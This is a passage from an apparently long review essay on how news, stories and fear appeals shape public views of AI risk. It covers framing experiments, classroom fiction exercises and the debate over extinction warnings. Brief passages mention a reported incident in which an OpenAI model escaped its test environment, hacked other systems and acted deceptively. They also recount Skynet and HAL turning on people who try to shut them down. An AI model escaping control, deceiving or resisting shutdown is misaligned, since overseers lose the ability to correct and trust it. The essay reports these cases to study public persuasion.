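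The two versions appeared to have similar effects on 12 of the 13 outcomes, which included fear of losing control, trust in safety testing and views on who is to blame for harm. The result for the other outcome was unclear. The "Doomsday" packet did change some views, so the method could detect a change. This suggests that what an article reports matters more than whether it uses human-sounding verbs.

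I would not apply the result to the blackmail headlines, though, because the texts were calm explanations, and swapping "think" for "mechanisms" is a gentler change than removing the word "blackmail". The experiment also can't show how years of such language affect readers. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that people described a chatbot in more human terms after reading the "Doomsday" packet, but the data were only about 2.7 times more likely if there was a change than if there was none. They call a slightly larger ratio weak elsewhere in the paper.

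### Risk and progress

In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) tested wording and framing together in Germany. In their first experiment, 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. Some versions stressed progress and others stressed risk. The versions also differed in whether they portrayed the chatbot as warm and empathetic, precise and objective, or neither.

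The headline result is that the progress article raised trust in AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, or about a third of an SD. But this applies only to articles with neither kind of description. The table, which I calculated from the paper's results, shows trust in each version compared with the plain risk article:

| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
| --- | --- | --- |
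| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
| Warm and empathetic | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Precise and objective | +0.48 | +0.43 |

The plain risk article differed from the others. When an article described the chatbot as warm or precise, stressing progress rather than risk made little difference. The experiment had no neutral article, so it can't show whether stressing progress raises trust or stressing risk lowers it.

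In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that focused on either risk or progress, then used a chatbot to learn about a different subject. The article had no clear overall effect on their opinion of the chatbot. Those who read about progress were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot slightly more, but this indirect effect on trust was only about 0.05 points. Direct experience may influence opinion more than a short article does, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

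Larger changes are possible on subjects that people haven't thought about much. In Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2,142 Americans read one of several short texts or nothing. The critical text warned that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country, while the favourable one described how AI could save energy in buildings. On scales from −100 to 100, the texts changed answers by these amounts:

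| Outcome | Favourable text | Critical text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (n.s.) | −10.5 |
| AI companies need stricter environmental rules | −4.2 (n.s.) | +5.4 |
| I will use chatbots more | −0.6 (n.s.) | −9.3 |

The texts changed the belief they addressed far more than they changed support for regulation. Whether they cited a scientist or a news outlet made almost no difference. Neither text told a story, so plain facts and projections can also change people's beliefs a lot, at least for a few minutes.

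Both texts drew on published research, but each left out what the other included, and they shifted readers' views in opposite directions. A reader of either one could end up with a less balanced view than before without having read anything false. Readers of either text also rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than people who had read nothing, by 4 to 5 points out of 100. They may have known as much as before but become more aware of how little they knew.

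### What people take from the news

Outside experiments, readers see many articles with different frames. In a count of news about AI from March to October 2020, Brewer and colleagues found that 55% presented AI as social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box, meaning a technology with catastrophic or uncontrollable effects. But when they asked Americans in March 2020 for their first thought about AI, 13% mentioned dangers of this kind and 9% mentioned progress.

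So people don't simply absorb whichever frame is more common. Frightening articles may be easier to remember, or the fears may come from films and conversations. People who followed technology news more often were more likely to mention both progress and danger, and less likely to mention science fiction. The news may give them something other than science fiction to think of, or people who already know about AI may be more likely to read technology news.

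The balance of coverage has probably changed since then. Ryazanov and co-authors analysed 5,846 English-language articles from the months around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found that attention to AI rose tenfold in the following six months and the articles linked AI more closely with danger. In the Pew surveys, Americans' concern also jumped between 2022 and 2023, but millions of people tried ChatGPT for themselves in those same months.

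## Can stories teach how AI works, beyond raising concern?

In a classroom or workshop, people may have to explain why the AI system in a story failed, argue with someone who disagrees, or write the plot themselves. They should learn more this way than from a news story about AI, which most people read once and never have to explain. But few of the people who run such exercises have tested what participants learned.

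### Science fiction in computing courses

Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei (2018), in *How to Teach Computer Ethics through Science Fiction*, describe a course, taught seven times at two American universities, in which students analyse science fiction stories using the main schools of ethics, which stress duties, character or consequences. The authors prefer stories to case studies because a case study usually identifies the dilemma already, whereas at work somebody has to notice it first. They point out that a student could get full marks in an ethics exam and then ignore ethics in a job.

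They judge the course a success because it filled up, students rated it highly, and it brought nominations for teaching awards. None of this shows whether students got better at noticing a problem.

*Experience Report* (Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how instructors at six institutions used a textbook that includes 12 science fiction stories. At one university in Chicago, each student leads a small group's discussion of a story. At Carleton University in Canada, groups play people with a stake in the story and argue from their points of view. At the University of Michigan-Flint, students finish by writing a code of ethics for a new technology, such as image generation.

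Students mostly liked these courses. Carleton's averaged 4.73 out of 5 in teaching evaluations, and about 75% of the Chicago students reported feeling more empathy or compassion for other people. Some complained that the Chicago course was "too much like an English class". Students at Simmons University in Boston wanted a system for telling right from wrong, and were sometimes frustrated by stories with contrived moral ambiguity.

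Many University of Kentucky students read the textbook's stories, which their assignments required, but skipped the rest of the book. They may have missed the explanations, as readers of *AI 2041* can if they skip Lee's essays.

The evidence consists of course evaluations, students' reflections and the instructors' impressions. There was no comparison group, and three of the six instructors who wrote the report had also co-written the textbook. A fairer test would give half the class a story and the other half a case study with the same dilemma. All the students would then read a long, messy description of a new project and look for the ethical problem in it, which is the skill stories are supposed to teach.

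### Writing an episode of *Black Mirror*

Casey Fiesler, of the University of Colorado Boulder, designed an exercise in which students invent an episode of *Black Mirror*. Small groups choose a current technology or issue, imagine its next stage, and decide what could go wrong and whose story would show it best. They write a blurb on a slide that looks like a Netflix page. Then they discuss a "Light Mirror", meaning what people could do now to prevent that future.

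Fiesler has also run the exercise outside universities. In the session described in Mozilla's *The Black Mirror Writers' Room*, participants considered regulation, technology design and social change as ways to avoid the future they had plotted. In a related exercise, which Fiesler describes on the website How We Get To Next, people think about regulating a technology from an existing episode.

For *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, Klassen and Fiesler (2022) interviewed 12 instructors who had used this exercise or a similar one. In one group's episode, an AI interview system bars an autistic applicant from every future job for not making eye contact. In another, a medical app that has replaced human diagnosis fails to recognise a pandemic.

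The second plot could show that students understand that a system that learned from past patients has no examples of a new disease. But students could also write it because they think machines are unreliable. To find out, a teacher would have to ask them why the app failed.

The instructors said that students enjoyed the exercise and used it to bring together ideas from the whole course. However, Klassen and Fiesler did not interview students, test what they learned or use a comparison group. They also found most of the instructors through public posts about using the exercise, so they probably missed instructors who tried it once and dropped it.

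One of the instructors warned that people who speculate about a technology tend to imagine a user like themselves and repeat stereotypes. Another worried about asking a class to imagine secret police with facial recognition when some students might come from places where the police already use it.

The exercise also gives students more practice at imagining harms than at judging how likely they are. A teacher could add practice at judging likelihood by asking each group what would have to happen before its episode came true, and which of those things have already happened.

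### Story-based lessons for children

Some of the best evidence on learning comes from children. In one experiment, two groups of young children played the same games about AI and robotics and used the same AI tools, but only one group had story books. The groups enjoyed the lessons about equally, but the group with books learned significantly more. Those children also mentioned the story more often when describing AI concepts, which fits the finding that people remember stories more easily than explanations.

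Children can also write the stories themselves, as primary school pupils did in *Using digital story writing as a pedagogy to develop AI literacy* (Ng, Luo and colleagues, 2022). In some more recent lessons, older pupils write their stories with generative AI. This makes any improvement harder to attribute to story writing, because the pupils also get practice with the tool.

Practice with AI can improve students' skills even without a story. *Fostering Elementary Students' AI Literacy in a Learning Environment* reports a three-week experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 145 fifth-graders to work with generative AI or use no technology. The AI group improved significantly in using AI. To find out what story writing adds, a teacher could have one class use a chatbot to write a story about AI and another use it to make a poster.

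### Asking the public to write the future

Researchers sometimes ask the public to write scenarios because experts may overlook harms that are obvious to other people. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, paid residents of the European Union £11 each to write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news in five years. The writers were news consumers, content creators and technology developers. They first read a short introduction to what the technology could do and where it failed.

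The team collected 156 stories and analysed 119, after removing 20 that were off topic and 17 that a chatbot might have written. In one story, an illustrator recognises his own drawing in an AI-generated picture. In another, criminals linked to former journalists hack a radio station.

Participants then had to say what could reduce the harm in their story and who should be responsible. Next, they read about a proposed European rule that would make organisations disclose when they had used AI to create something, and said whether the rule would change their story. This is a good question for a classroom because a student who has written about a fake video has to work out whether a label would have stopped people from believing it, and whether the video's maker would have added one.

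But Kieslich and colleagues wanted to learn from the participants, not teach them. They compared the harms that the three groups imagined, and did not measure what anyone knew before and after writing. Later work has a similar purpose. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) uses scenarios to find out which actions the public wants and whom it would hold accountable. A review, *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), found 56 papers in which people helped write, judge or discuss scenarios, and describes some of this work as aiming to understand how people see a technology.

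A language model can also write the scenarios. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) instructs the model not to offer solutions or let the characters reflect on what the story means. A teacher could use the same rules, since students have less to work out when the story explains its lesson.

### A story about your own life

The As-If Machine, the system that helps people write about a risk in their own lives, uses four AI programs. One writes the story's opening, a second predicts how the event would affect that person, and a third turns the prediction into a plot. The fourth suggests words during the six or seven minutes of writing, but participants accepted only about 17% of its suggestions.

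In experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, writing a story made cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites feel closer than reading an expert's story did, but its effect on policy support was much larger for satellites. The researchers did not test knowledge, and everyone answered straight after writing, but the participants' comments give some idea of what they learned. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the useful comments on what had worked were about discovering how much of daily life depends on satellites, including card and phone payments, so these participants had learned how an attack could affect them.

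In that experiment, about 17% of the complaints were that the story described the disruption without showing how an attack caused it or how better security could prevent it. In the science funding experiment, 13% of the complaints came from people who had focused on their own predicament and thought less about funding. Someone who wrote about losing a housing payment might also remember the overdraft and forget the duplicate wage record.

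Details could also backfire. The 14-month wait in the science funding story helped some people picture the problem but struck others as unbelievable. In the satellite experiment, two people complained that the system had added untrue details about their lives, such as a phone call to an aunt who had died.

### When does teaching become persuasion?

Whoever runs a system like this chooses the event and how strongly the AI steers the story. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use it to make an invented risk feel personal. They argue that people who write their own story are harder to manipulate than people who only read one. They also told participants in advance what the scenario was about, but another operator could skip that step. The system worked about as well on participants with unfavourable views of AI as on others, so disliking AI didn't protect people.

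A story written for one reader is also harder for anyone else to check. If a newspaper gets Denise Hall's case wrong, the city can complain and the paper can print a correction. But if an AI system writes a different version for each of 30,000 tenants, the city may never see the one that says the software is usually wrong.

One way to tell teaching from persuasion is to see whether people's beliefs get closer to the truth, whichever direction that is. The city's fraud software is wrong in 4% of cases. Suppose that two tenants estimate this figure before and after reading a story made for them:

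| | Before | After a persuasive story | After a good lesson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omar's estimate | 1% | 11% | 3% |
| Beth's estimate | 50% | 60% | 10% |

The persuasive story raises both estimates by 10 points. A campaigner might count that as a success, but Omar and Beth are now both further from the true figure of 4%. The lesson raises Omar's estimate and lowers Beth's, which brings both closer to it.

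This test doesn't work for policy questions without a correct answer, such as how much a government should spend on science. For those questions, a teacher could have students write two stories, one in which the government cuts the science budget and one in which it protects that budget by cutting something else. Both As-If Machine experiments used only bad futures.

### Explaining a number step by step

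A story can also help explain a statistic. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, tested this with 1,592 Americans the day before Thanksgiving 2020. Some saw a bar chart showing a 40% risk that someone at a ten-person dinner would have COVID-19. Others saw a series of pictures of an imaginary community, which explained how a 4% infection rate led to that figure. The rest read a personal account of catching the disease at a holiday dinner, either on its own or in a shorter version beside the chart.

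The researchers focused on the 532 people who planned to eat with guests from outside their household. Concern fell by about 5 points out of 100 among those who saw only the chart and hardly changed among those who saw the pictures. A month later, the groups did not differ in their concern or their holiday plans.

In a second experiment, with 1,592 people and an imaginary disease, those who saw the step-by-step pictures rated their own understanding about 12 points higher than those who saw a plain graphic. They also trusted the data more, but were not significantly more worried.

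People's ratings of their own understanding can't replace a test. The pictures made people feel that they understood the 40% figure, which was probably too high. If each of ten guests independently has a 4% chance of being infected, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Adding the ten 4% risks gives 40%, but this counts a dinner with two infected guests twice.

Similar pictures could still be useful for AI, where small risks also add up. If an AI agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a job, and the mistakes are independent, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps. Many people would probably guess a much lower figure.

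### Named risks and everyday products

People can know the name of a risk without recognising an example of it. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) looked for this gap in a survey of 139 students, most of them in computer science or data science. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They also read descriptions of 10 uses of AI, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits, and rated how risky each one was. These descriptions did not name the danger.

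The named risks received an average rating of 3.70, and the uses of AI averaged 2.98. (The paper also gives the second figure as 3.10, but the ten ratings average 2.98.) For example, privacy scored 3.98 as a named risk, while the smart-home assistant scored 3.14. Yu and colleagues conclude that students don't fully apply what they know about risks to realistic situations.

That may be true, but the survey can't show it, because its questions had no right answers. "Privacy" includes stolen medical records and government spying, so a student could reasonably worry more about privacy in general than about one smart-home assistant. The computing students were also more willing than the others to use the products. Yu and colleagues suspect overconfidence, but these students might have had a better idea of which products were safe.

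Concrete descriptions don't always alarm people, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Ward's finding that stories about AI harms raise concern. Ward's stories had victims, while the students read about useful products that hadn't gone wrong.

### What would a test of AI risk literacy contain?

Existing measures of AI literacy cover only part of what people need to know about risk. The measure used with the fifth-graders covers four areas: awareness, usage, evaluation and ethics. Risk could come up in the last two, but none of the four is specifically about how harms arise, how likely they are or what would reduce them. A pupil can get better at using a chatbot without learning any of that. The survey by Yu and colleagues covers risks from bias to autonomous weapons, but it measures concern about them rather than knowledge.

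A better test could keep their range of subjects and ask questions that have right answers. One of their examples is a platform that ranks job applicants. Suppose that this platform learned from a company's past hiring decisions:

| What the question tests | Question | Good answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What AI can do | The platform doesn't know applicants' sex. Can it still treat men and women differently? | Yes. Other details, such as membership of a women's football club, can reveal it. |
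| How harm arises | Why might it rank women lower? | The company used to favour men, and the platform learned to do the same. |
| How likely harm is | It rejected 30 of 1,000 qualified applicants. Is it worse than the old recruiters? | Its error rate is 3%, but we can't tell without knowing theirs. |
| What would reduce it | Should the company tell the platform to be fair, or compare its scores for applications that differ only in such details? | Compare the scores, because that would show whether there is a problem. |

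The test should also include harmless cases, so people can't do well just by being suspicious. If five of ten products have a serious flaw, someone who calls them all dangerous, or all safe, gets five right. Only people who can tell the products apart will score higher.

To find out whether a story taught people anything, researchers would give the test to one group that had read the story and another that had read a plain explanation of the same length. Some questions should apply the idea to a new setting. After Denise's story, for instance, they could ask how a bank's software might wrongly freeze an account. Both groups should take the test again a few weeks later, since the story's main advantage may be that people remember it.

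Nobody knows how likely loss of control is, so for that risk, people taking the test could instead explain what evidence should make someone more or less worried. A good answer might be that people should worry more if AI systems resisted correction in realistic tests, and less if researchers could reliably check a system's goals before its release. Someone who has only learned to be afraid would probably find it harder to say what should make people worry less.

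## Do stories of human extinction move people or put them off?

Campaigners who fear that AI could end humanity disagree about whether to say so. Some think the subject makes people stop listening, and would rather talk about how AI affects jobs and children. Others think the public should hear about the largest danger plainly, from people who believe in it. The first group mainly wants millions of voters to press for regulation, while the second also wants to persuade officials and experts, and to be open about its views.

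### Three reasons to leave extinction out

Trippenbach and colleagues argue against extinction warnings. They think only public pressure will get strong AI laws past the technology lobby, and they give three psychological reasons why talk of extinction doesn't create that pressure.

The first is death. According to terror management theory, reminders that we will die make us anxious, and we control the anxiety by defending our self-esteem and our existing worldview. Someone who reads that AI may kill everyone could ease that anxiety by deciding that the writer is a crank.

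The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's speed at some task doubles every six months, so it is 4 times as fast after a year. Someone who expects the same increase every year will predict that it will be 16 times as fast after five years, but it will be 1,024 times as fast. A scenario like *AI 2027* may therefore feel unrealistic even to readers who accept its starting point. However, AI's effect on jobs also depends on how fast it improves, and people readily worry about their jobs.

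The third reason is that people engage more easily with information about their own lives. Many parents can imagine a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Writers may be able to make a takeover feel closer by setting it in readers' own lives. The As-If Machine did this with a cyberattack on satellites.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the first and third reasons apply to AI, and they report none for the second.

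### A contest between eighteen sentences

They tested the messages themselves in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans, to find out what would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. A typical respondent saw each message about three times.

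Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Existential risk had the lowest average score and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Forced choices stop respondents from rating every message highly, but they show only which messages people prefer, not how much any message changes what people believe or do. One of the 18 messages would rank first even if none of them persuaded anyone. Suppose 20% of people would sign a petition without reading a message, 30% would sign after reading one about jobs, and 28% would sign after reading one about extinction. The extinction message would be almost as effective as the jobs message, yet respondents could choose the jobs message nearly every time they compared the two.

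Respondents also had to guess what would make them act, and nobody checked whether they acted. The team's focus groups give reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

An average score can also hide a few people who respond strongly. An extinction message that turns one person in a hundred into an activist and bores the rest would score badly in this contest, although it might help a movement more than a message that everyone mildly likes. Trippenbach and colleagues note that such warnings did move the people who now work on AI safety, but they consider those people unusual.

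All 18 messages were single sentences, which leaves little room for an argument or a story. One sounded like a story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It scored so badly that it pulled down the average for the mental health theme. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

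Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about tangible harm work better than "emotionally vivid but detached storytelling". But their result may only show that a story needs more than 14 words, since readers can hardly identify with a speaker who has no name, age or history. Ward's stories about victims of AI were long enough to describe a person and an event, and they raised concern slightly more than statistics did.

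### The case for saying it plainly

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues instead for speaking confidently about the danger. He thinks listeners notice embarrassment, so people who seem ashamed of their fears about AI invite others to dismiss them. He also thinks speakers can sound confident because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI laboratories share their concern.

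One of his examples is a dinner with an elected official, where he encouraged the other guests to speak frankly. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that "superintelligence wiping us completely off the map" was a far greater worry and might begin within three years.

Soares also argues that a mild message can arouse suspicion. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required AI companies to file something like annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised its drafters to mention extinction and ask for tougher rules. He thinks politicians suspected the bill was meant to protect big companies from competition, because people who really expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. A friend who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly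 weaker version might have become law. Soares admits that the veto fits both views.

Soares's newer evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised the book strongly. But they reached many other endorsers through friends of friends, and few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied. Most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had endorsed it publicly.

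This is reasonable evidence that some influential people will listen to a blunt warning. We can learn little from it about the general public, and the silence of those members of Congress suggests they thought agreeing openly could hurt them politically.

Part of Soares's case is about honesty, and would hold even if stories of extinction put people off. A researcher who expects human extinction but talks only about job losses misleads the audience about what they believe. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that job losses are a real concern and that no campaign can mention everything. That defence works better for an organisation that chooses one subject than for an expert asked by a journalist what they fear most.

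### What the Harvard audience can tell us

Soares has also tested a blunt warning in person. The audience's average estimate of the risk was about 6 percentage points higher after his talk at Harvard than before it, and newcomers' estimates rose the most.

People who had heard only a little about the subject also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. If talk of extinction made people defensive, these newcomers should have been the most likely to reject it. Kestin and Soares report that people with different levels of familiarity started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' estimates did not simply have more room to rise.

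But the audience was self-selected. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Anyone put off by the subject had probably stayed at home. Forty people answered the survey before the talk but not the one after, and some may have left because they disliked what they heard.

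The study also had no control group, and the audience heard Kestin's objections as well as the warning. One objection was that language models might be easier to make safe than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. An audience may trust a frightening claim more after hearing someone challenge it, so the same warning by itself on a poster might have a different effect.

### Does fear persuade?

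There is much more evidence on frightening health messages, because campaigners have argued about them for decades. A fear appeal describes a danger to get people to act against it, such as by getting vaccinated. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. Compared with a less frightening message or none, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

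Very frightening messages didn't seem to work better than moderately frightening ones, though. Across 21 samples that compared the two, the average difference was −0.05 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. So someone who is already frightened by a disaster that kills millions may be no more likely to act on a warning that everyone will die.

The action a message recommends matters more. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Allen found that strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also gave people confidence in the recommended action. Without that confidence, it produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a similar pattern, with an effect of about 0.43 SD for messages that gave people this confidence and about 0.21 SD for messages that didn't. They did not find that messages without it did harm.

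Confidence can mean believing that the action works or believing that you are able to do it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people:

| What the frightening message says about the action | Effect (SD) |
| --- | --- |
| It works | 0.35 |
| It doesn't work | 0.23 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 0.18 |
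| You can do it | 0.29 |
| It is hard to do | 0.09 |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 0.31 |

Telling people that the action works was the only approach that made a statistically significant difference compared with saying nothing. So a message about AI that includes a legislator's phone number may do less good than one that explains what a call could achieve.

It is harder to explain how a person's action would reduce the danger from AI than from a disease. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who has it, but a phone call about AI helps only if many other people call, the legislature passes a law and the law works. Environmental and social problems are similar, and in the 11 comparisons on those subjects the effect was 0.06 SD, compared with 0.55 SD for cancer. However, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear differences between subjects, so some of this gap may be due to chance.

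Research has found that fear appeals work better when they ask for a single action than for a repeated one. So a frightened reader may be more willing to call a legislator about one bill than to join a movement.

Even then, an intention may not lead to action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* is a systematic review of 54 articles. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

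### Do reminders of death backfire?

Terror management theory once seemed to have very strong support. An analysis of 277 experiments found an average effect of r = 0.35, or about 0.75 SD. In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death and others write about something like dental pain. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, everyone judges an essay that criticises their country. The theory predicts that people who have thought about death will judge it more harshly.

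More recently, researchers have often failed to find this effect. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, describe five studies that used the standard procedure and did not find it. In the first, with 203 people, those who had written about their own death gave the critical essay an average rating of 3.55 out of 7, and everyone else gave it 3.56.

That study also came closer than most to the subject of extinction. Forty-seven participants wrote about a sudden end to all human life, and their responses did not differ clearly from those of the 41 who wrote about dental pain. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but it found no sign of a strong one.

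*Are we truly special and unique?* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia et al., 2019) repeated a different experiment with 128 volunteers and found no evidence that thinking about death affected them. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard et al., 2022) pooled 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 SD, but adjusting for selective publication and flexible analysis reduced it to between −0.36 and 0.15 SD.

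These failures don't prove the theory false, and Treger and colleagues don't claim they do. Judging an essay about America is also very different from rejecting a warning about AI. The research on fear appeals tests responses to warnings more directly, because the messages in 89 of the 248 samples mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked three of the theory's predictions about when mentioning death would make a message stronger or weaker, and none held.

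Trippenbach and colleagues' results don't fit the theory well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, though both presumably make people think of death. Focus group participants also kept bringing up the suicides of two teenagers. A simpler explanation is that people know that nuclear weapons exist and that suicides happen, but doubt that AI could kill everyone.

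### Fear and fatalism

Some frightened people may accept the warning but conclude that nobody can do anything about it. Such fatalism would explain how a message could raise concern without leading to action. Most people in the British survey by Cave and colleagues doubted that they could influence AI, but such a survey can't show whether warnings cause this doubt.

The evidence on AI doesn't clearly show that fear makes people fatalistic. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that people who fear that AI may become uncontrollable also worry more that regulation is insufficient. People who had given up would have less reason to care about weak rules. But the finding is only a correlation, and someone can think the rules are too weak while believing that nobody will improve them.

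In Johanna's experiment, a frightening article about existential risk raised support for a federal AI agency about as much as a hopeful one. In Wilson's uncontrolled pilot, 56% of people who read a three-minute article on superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. However, expressing support in a survey takes no effort, and people who feel fatalistic about AI can still do it.

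The reaction can also be mixed. After *The Day After* aired, people had less faith in political action but were more likely to intend to take it.

### A true story about an escaped AI

If people mainly doubt that a catastrophe could happen, a real incident might persuade them better than a more frightening prediction. Focus groups in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence for this. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these groups, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it.

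In the first round, the script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of what Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

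Participants also began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script may have encouraged this by acknowledging that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film. Here these references seem to have helped people talk about the incident, perhaps because they had just heard that it was real.

Engagious gives no scores or numbers of participants, so its "sizable persuasive effect" is hard to judge. The second script also differed in other ways, such as calling AI dehumanising instead of saying that it makes people dumber. A model that breaks out of a test environment is evidence that developers can lose control of a system, but it doesn't show that a system could kill everyone, so listeners may have drawn a larger conclusion than the incident supports.

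Engagious recommends a script that combines the two sides' approaches. It begins with jobs, children and other present concerns, moves on to the incident and then to catastrophe, and ends with specific laws. Engagious doesn't report comparing this order with any other, so it's unclear whether starting with present harms made the later warnings more convincing.

The participants' objections were often about whether regulation would work. Some conservative men said nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". The research on fear appeals suggests that campaigners should answer such doubts before they try to make the danger sound worse.

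### Did extinction warnings fail?

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that extinction warnings had not led to mass mobilisation. A year later, polls still did not show AI as a top priority for most Americans.

This fits their claim, but it doesn't show that their alternative works better. By then, newspapers had covered the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine at length, and most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The two most successful themes in the message test had not made AI a top priority either.

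It is also unclear how many people had heard a serious argument about extinction. If most participants in the Engagious groups had missed a recent incident that horrified them when they learned of it, they may have missed the arguments too. The public may not have properly heard the message, let alone rejected it. But 70% of voters already agreed in 2023 that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, so disagreement can't be the whole problem.

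Political events are no easier to interpret. A single legislator can introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and a candidate who campaigns on AI may be responding to anger about data centres. To credit extinction warnings with these events, we would need to know that voters or legislators who heard them behaved differently from similar people who didn't.

The answer may also depend on which policy a campaign promotes. Engagious found that participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for crises. A campaign for measures like these may not need to mention extinction.

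Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about children and jobs will lead to laws, such as requirements for independent audits and tests before release, that also reduce the largest risks. They admit that the effort could produce only age limits for chatbots. The changes companies made after the two teenagers' deaths were mostly protections for minors.

The six measures did not include a ban on superintelligence. Parents who worry about their children's chatbots have little reason to support such a ban, so campaigners will have to explain at some point what they think a superintelligence would do.

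## How can dramatisation mislead?

A campaigner who explains what a superintelligence would do has to give it a motive, and the one many people already have in mind from films is hatred of humans. Writers can mislead people this way without meaning to, because what a plot needs often makes a forecast worse.

### Machines that hate us

In the usual argument about loss of control, a machine such as the paperclip maximiser acts against people because they could get in its way, not because it hates them. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in skluug's forum post on AI risk and *The Terminator*, thinks films in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity" have damaged work on the problem.

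The motive a story gives a dangerous machine affects which remedies seem sensible. A story about a machine that hates people can make it seem that a company could remove the danger by building one without emotions, but a system without emotions could still pursue the wrong goal. A viewer who has learned to look for hostility might also trust a dangerous system because it is polite.

But the complaint is partly unfair to the films. As skluug points out, Skynet, the defence computer in the *Terminator* films, attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the second film it fights back when they try to shut it down. HAL turns on the crew in *2001* because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. Both plots are close to the usual argument about AI risk. Viewers may not remember Skynet's motive, though, since the explanation takes a few seconds and the killing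 takes up much of the film. Researchers could test this by asking viewers why Skynet attacked.

Films may mislead people about how a conflict between humans and AI would go. *Position* (2024), a paper that criticises exaggerated claims about AI, cites a study of 134 highly rated science fiction films in which 74 of the 108 AI robots had a humanlike shape. In a common plot, people look down on self-aware machines that want to survive, and the machines then threaten humanity. Giving the machines bodies means that a hero can shoot them. skluug concedes that *The Terminator* shows a broadly fair fight, probably because there would be no film if humans had no chance. Audiences could therefore become too frightened of robots with guns and too confident that people would win.

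### Why detail is convincing

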